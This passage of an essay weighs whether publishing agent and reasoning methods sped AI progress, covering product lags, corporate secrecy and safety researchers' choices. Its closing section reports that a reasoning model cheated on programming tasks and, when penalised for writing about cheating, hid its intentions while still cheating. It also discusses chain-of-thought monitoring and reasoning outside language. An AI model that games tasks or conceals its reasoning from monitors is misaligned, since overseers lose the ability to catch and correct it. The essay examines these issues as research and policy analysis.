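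The critic underestimated the idea's value. OpenAI released o1 nineteen months after the exchange, and training on written reasoning proved very important.

The critic did better on timing. If not knowing the idea had been the main obstacle, strong reasoning models should have followed soon after the 2022 papers, but they took more than two years. OpenAI had also been training models on written solutions to maths problems since 2021, before Google's prompting paper.

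It's also unclear how much anyone could have gained from the trick in 2020. Christiano writes that it didn't spread partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and partly because it didn't yet work very well. The large gain that Wei and colleagues reported for GPT-3 came from a version that OpenAI had trained further, so it doesn't show how well the original would have done. Conjecture was right that the method would make models much more capable, but there's little evidence that wider knowledge of it in 2020 would have brought o1 forward by a similar amount.

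### Can a small head start grow?

Conjecture also drew a graph in which a small early gain in AI capability leads to a much larger gain later, so that dangerous AI arrives far sooner. Shah objected that this doesn't follow if progress is exponential. Let capability *C* grow at the rate d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, and let a discovery multiply it by *f*. Every later level then arrives sooner by

ln(*f*) / *k*

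and the date of the discovery makes no difference. If capability doubles every year, a discovery that doubles it at a stroke saves exactly one year, whether it comes early or late. Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to illustrate that effects compound. Another commenter pointed out that its "small" increase was equal to a full doubling.

A head start can grow under other assumptions. One commenter mentioned hyperbolic growth, where progress accelerates until capability would become infinite on a particular date. With d*C*/d*t* = *kC*², a discovery that multiplies capability by *f* divides the time left until that date by *f*. A 10% improvement brings the date forward by about 11 months if there are ten years left, but by only about two months if there are two years left. Early publication matters much more on this model, but nobody in the thread had evidence that AI progress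 follows it.

Christiano expects a head start to shrink. He guesses that speeding up AI by one day in 2023 through better agents would slow it by about half a day later, and he considers anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He reasons that because companies were spending billions on larger models and much less on agents, extra work on agents in 2023 would use up easy improvements that companies would otherwise have made later, when they had more money for them. Progress also depends on chips, trained engineers and finished products, which take time to produce. If a paper sped up agents by six months at first and later progress slowed by half that amount, the lasting acceleration would be three months.

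There is little evidence for this slowdown. A commenter from AI Impacts, a research group, described an unpublished check of past technologies in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of later progress. That counts against Christiano's guess, but the data were limited and the commenter said they had not done rigorous statistics.

Investment is the weakest part of every estimate. Christiano argues that many people were already pushing AI forward as fast as they could, so a few more enthusiasts would add relatively little. He also observes that tools such as LangChain and AutoGPT caught on before they worked well. This fits Conjecture's account in one respect, since an agent design can attract attention well before it's useful. But ChatGPT, which became hugely popular, was released in November 2022, soon after ReAct, and nobody has worked out how much of the later investment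 was due to the papers.

### From paper to product

One might hope to get a better estimate by counting the months between each paper and a product that resembles it.

| Method | Later product or feature | Lag in months | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, Jan 2022 | OpenAI's o1, Sep 2024 | 32 | Documented for the general idea |
| ReAct, Oct 2022 | OpenAI's function calling, Jun 2023 | 8 | Resemblance |
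| CAMEL, Mar 2023 | Claude's Research feature, Apr 2025 | 25 | Partial resemblance |
| Reflexion, Mar 2023 | Anthropic's dreaming, reported May 2026 | 38 | Partial resemblance |
| Voyager, May 2023 | Anthropic's Agent Skills, Oct 2025 | 29 | Partial resemblance |
| AutoGen, Aug 2023 | Microsoft's Agent Framework, Oct 2025 | 26 | Documented |

These lags depend heavily on the dates chosen. Chain-of-thought took 50 months to reach o1, counting from the AI Dungeon players. ReAct took eight months to reach function calling, but LangChain's first code appeared in about the same month as the paper, and Alibaba didn't publish its ReAct-based research agent until 2025. Tree of Thoughts has no row because no widely used agent has adopted its design, so an average of the lags would leave out the method that has taken longest.

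Even the exact time between a paper and a feature based on it doesn't show how much sooner the feature arrived because of the paper. That also depends on when the company would have released the feature without the paper. Suppose two companies each release a feature 24 months after the paper that describes it. The first would have thought of it within those 24 months anyway, so the paper saved no time. The second would have needed 36 months without the paper, so the paper saved a year.

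The lag between ReAct and OpenAI's function calling is the shortest in the table, but publishing ReAct may have hardly sped up its release. OpenAI already had WebGPT and plugins, so it could easily have released function calling in June 2023 even if nobody had published ReAct.

Long lags provide some evidence about slack. If a company can read about a method for more than two years before it ships anything similar, it probably wasn't held back by ignorance of the method for most of that time. The company might also have overlooked the paper or tried the idea too early. Reflexion, for example, may have been less useful until agents could work long enough to have something worth remembering.

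### Leaders, rivals and open-weight developers

Publication probably saved the leading companies the least time. Google researchers helped write many of the papers, and OpenAI had its own related projects. These companies are closer to the top row of the first table, because their own staff are likely to find a simple method soon after a new model makes it useful.

A rival without such a team might have waited longer, but it could also learn from a competitor's launch. OpenAI kept most of o1's training method secret but announced that reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, and that results improved with more training and more computation on each answer. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1 with a detailed description of its training. The short gap suggests that withholding the method protected OpenAI's lead only briefly, but it doesn't show how much the announcement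 helped DeepSeek, which may have started well before o1 appeared.

Developers of open-weight models probably gained the most. They can use a published training recipe without repeating all the failed experiments behind it, and they often publish their own improvements. Without DeepSeek's paper, a small team might have needed years to build a reasoning model, or might never have built one. Alibaba's use of ReAct is a weaker example, because ReAct's loop is so simple.

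The answer depends on what "capable agents arrived" means. Publication made little difference to when the first very capable agent from any company appeared, because that depended on the leading company's schedule. It probably did more to bring forward the point at which many organisations could build or run such an agent.

Publishing a scaffold design may also help rivals less than publishing a training technique. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some advances, such as flash attention (a faster way to do one of a model's main calculations), help nearly every model, while a scaffold that helps one model can make another worse. They also speculate that companies will increasingly train a model and its scaffold together. Anthropic, for instance, can train Claude inside Claude Code and then adjust Claude Code to suit the new Claude. A rival could copy the scaffold and still lack the model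 that fits it. Gundlach and colleagues have no data showing that Anthropic already benefits from this.

### What companies keep secret

Companies' secrecy suggests that they think publication helps competitors. When OpenAI released o1, its reasons for hiding the raw chains of thought included user experience, monitoring the model's reasoning and competitive advantage. Codex still receives its model's full reasoning only in encrypted form. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish and could delay strategically important papers on generative AI for six months.

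These choices suggest that both companies expected openness to help their competitors. DeepMind's six-month delay is a crude estimate of how long it thought a lead was worth protecting. But a company cares about its position relative to rivals, so it would have reason to hide a method that let a rival catch up, even if sharing the method would not make the best agent arrive any sooner.

A competitor that could collect o1's raw chains of thought could train its own model to imitate them without understanding how OpenAI had produced them. OpenAI would therefore have had a commercial reason to hide the chains even if it had published a full paper on its method.

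OpenAI publishes Codex's source code, and Anthropic has published its skills format and detailed advice on orchestrators and subagents, but both companies disclose much less about how they train their models. They seem to think that rivals would gain more from training methods and data than from planning designs, which fits METR's finding that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own scaffolds. Openness also has commercial benefits, since a shared skills format makes it easier for Anthropic's customers to use skills that other people write.

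### Safety researchers helped too

Some of the people most worried about fast progress in AI also worked on readable reasoning. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, announced its Visible Thoughts Project in November 2021, the same month as the scratchpad paper. It offered $200,000 for the first examples of interactive stories in the style of AI Dungeon, annotated with the thoughts behind each passage, and up to $1 million more for a large collection. MIRI hoped that models trained on such stories would produce thoughts that people could read and check. It recognised that the training might also make the models more capable, though that wasn't the goal.

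There is no sign that o1 or any other commercial reasoning model drew on MIRI's project. Two months after the announcement, Wei and colleagues used eight short examples to get a model to write out its reasoning, which made a large collection unnecessary for that purpose.

Christiano traces his idea of language model agents back even further, to posts he wrote in 2015 and 2016, in which models solve harder problems by writing chains of thought and splitting up tasks. He later worked at OpenAI, so safety research is one plausible source of the discussions he remembers there, although no public document establishes this.

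In his 2023 post, he mainly argued for sharing what researchers learn about agents' abilities. He thought that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and that governments respond to evidence of dangerous abilities. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits of sharing at five to ten times the harm from any acceleration. He didn't think people should deliberately speed up agents for the sake of safety. ARC Evals, the evaluation team that later became METR, was more cautious. When it described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that summer, it left out the transcripts and the details of its agents.

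Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, faced a similar trade-off. She planned to fund better measurements of what language models and agents could do, but expected this to shorten the time until superhuman AI. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023) reports that she asked 47 experienced people in the field about this, and 30 replied. Of those, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative. Eleven said their first instinct was to feel torn.

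The survey is better evidence about measurement than about new methods. One respondent, Oliver Habryka, leaned positive but said his answer depended on how much research on more capable agents the grants would fund. MIRI's Nate Soares had no idea, because he thought tests might create a false sense of security. We also don't know what the 17 people who didn't reply thought.

In practice, measuring agents is hard to separate from developing them. A critic whose post Nonlinear turned into a podcast episode objected that the grants would fund agents as well as tests, and mentioned OpenDevin, an open-source coding agent later renamed OpenHands. Max Nadeau of Open Philanthropy, which has since been renamed Coefficient Giving, had acknowledged in a webinar that people who build a benchmark often put some work into a capable agent to run on it, though he expected most of the effort to go into measurement.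 The programme also produced some of the intended benefit. According to Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track for the role they are expected to play*, developers have used several of the resulting benchmarks to test frontier models before release.

### Publishing planning research or holding it back

People who favor publishing new planning methods can cite the independent discoveries of chain-of-thought. If a method takes only a prompt and a few examples, someone else will probably find it soon, and secrecy would mostly delay people who can't see the leading companies' internal work, including outside evaluators. Andy Matuschak infers in his notes from the long gap between GPT-3 and the chain-of-thought paper that it may not be possible to assess a model's abilities reliably before its release. Evaluators who don't know the best way to prompt a model will underestimate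 it, and companies make this more likely when they keep their planning methods private.

People who favour withholding research can point to chain-of-thought, which looked like a modest prompting trick in early 2022 and became the basis of a new way to train models. Its authors could hardly have known how much it would add, and nobody can withdraw a method once other people are using it. The company Conjecture adds that any one group can publish on its own judgement, so the most optimistic group tends to decide for everyone. The case for secrecy is stronger for a costly training recipe than for a prompt, because rivals would take longer to find the recipe themselves.

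A method's effect on oversight matters as well as its effect on speed. Christiano favoured agents built from steps that people can understand, because a person can see what such an agent is doing and intervene. He thought better agents would let weaker models, which are less likely to deceive their developers, do the same work. In the LessWrong discussion of his post, a commenter predicted that companies would instead use reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks.

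The commenter was largely right about training, as o1, R1 and Kimi K2.5 show. But much of what agents do is still readable. They call tools, write briefs for subagents and load skills in ordinary language, and many also write out their reasoning, even if companies don't show users all of it. This reasoning is useful for oversight only while it reflects what the model is doing. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that a second model could catch a reasoning model cheating on programming tasks by reading its chain of thought. But when they trained the model not to write thoughts about cheating, it learned to hide its intentions and often kept cheating.

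*Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* weighs the same two effects for reasoning models in general. It suggests that these models may have brought human-level AI about a year closer, but also that they make oversight through chains of thought more useful, provided developers can't switch to reasoning outside language. The one-year estimate covers the whole approach, so it shouldn't be credited to the publication of any paper.

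A paper on how to keep a model's written reasoning an accurate record of how it reaches its answers might speed up agents a little while making them easier to supervise. Methods that let a model reason without writing anything down, such as the recurrent design that Geiping and colleagues published in 2025, could speed up agents and make them harder to supervise. Researchers therefore have good reason to think longer before publishing the second kind of work than the first.
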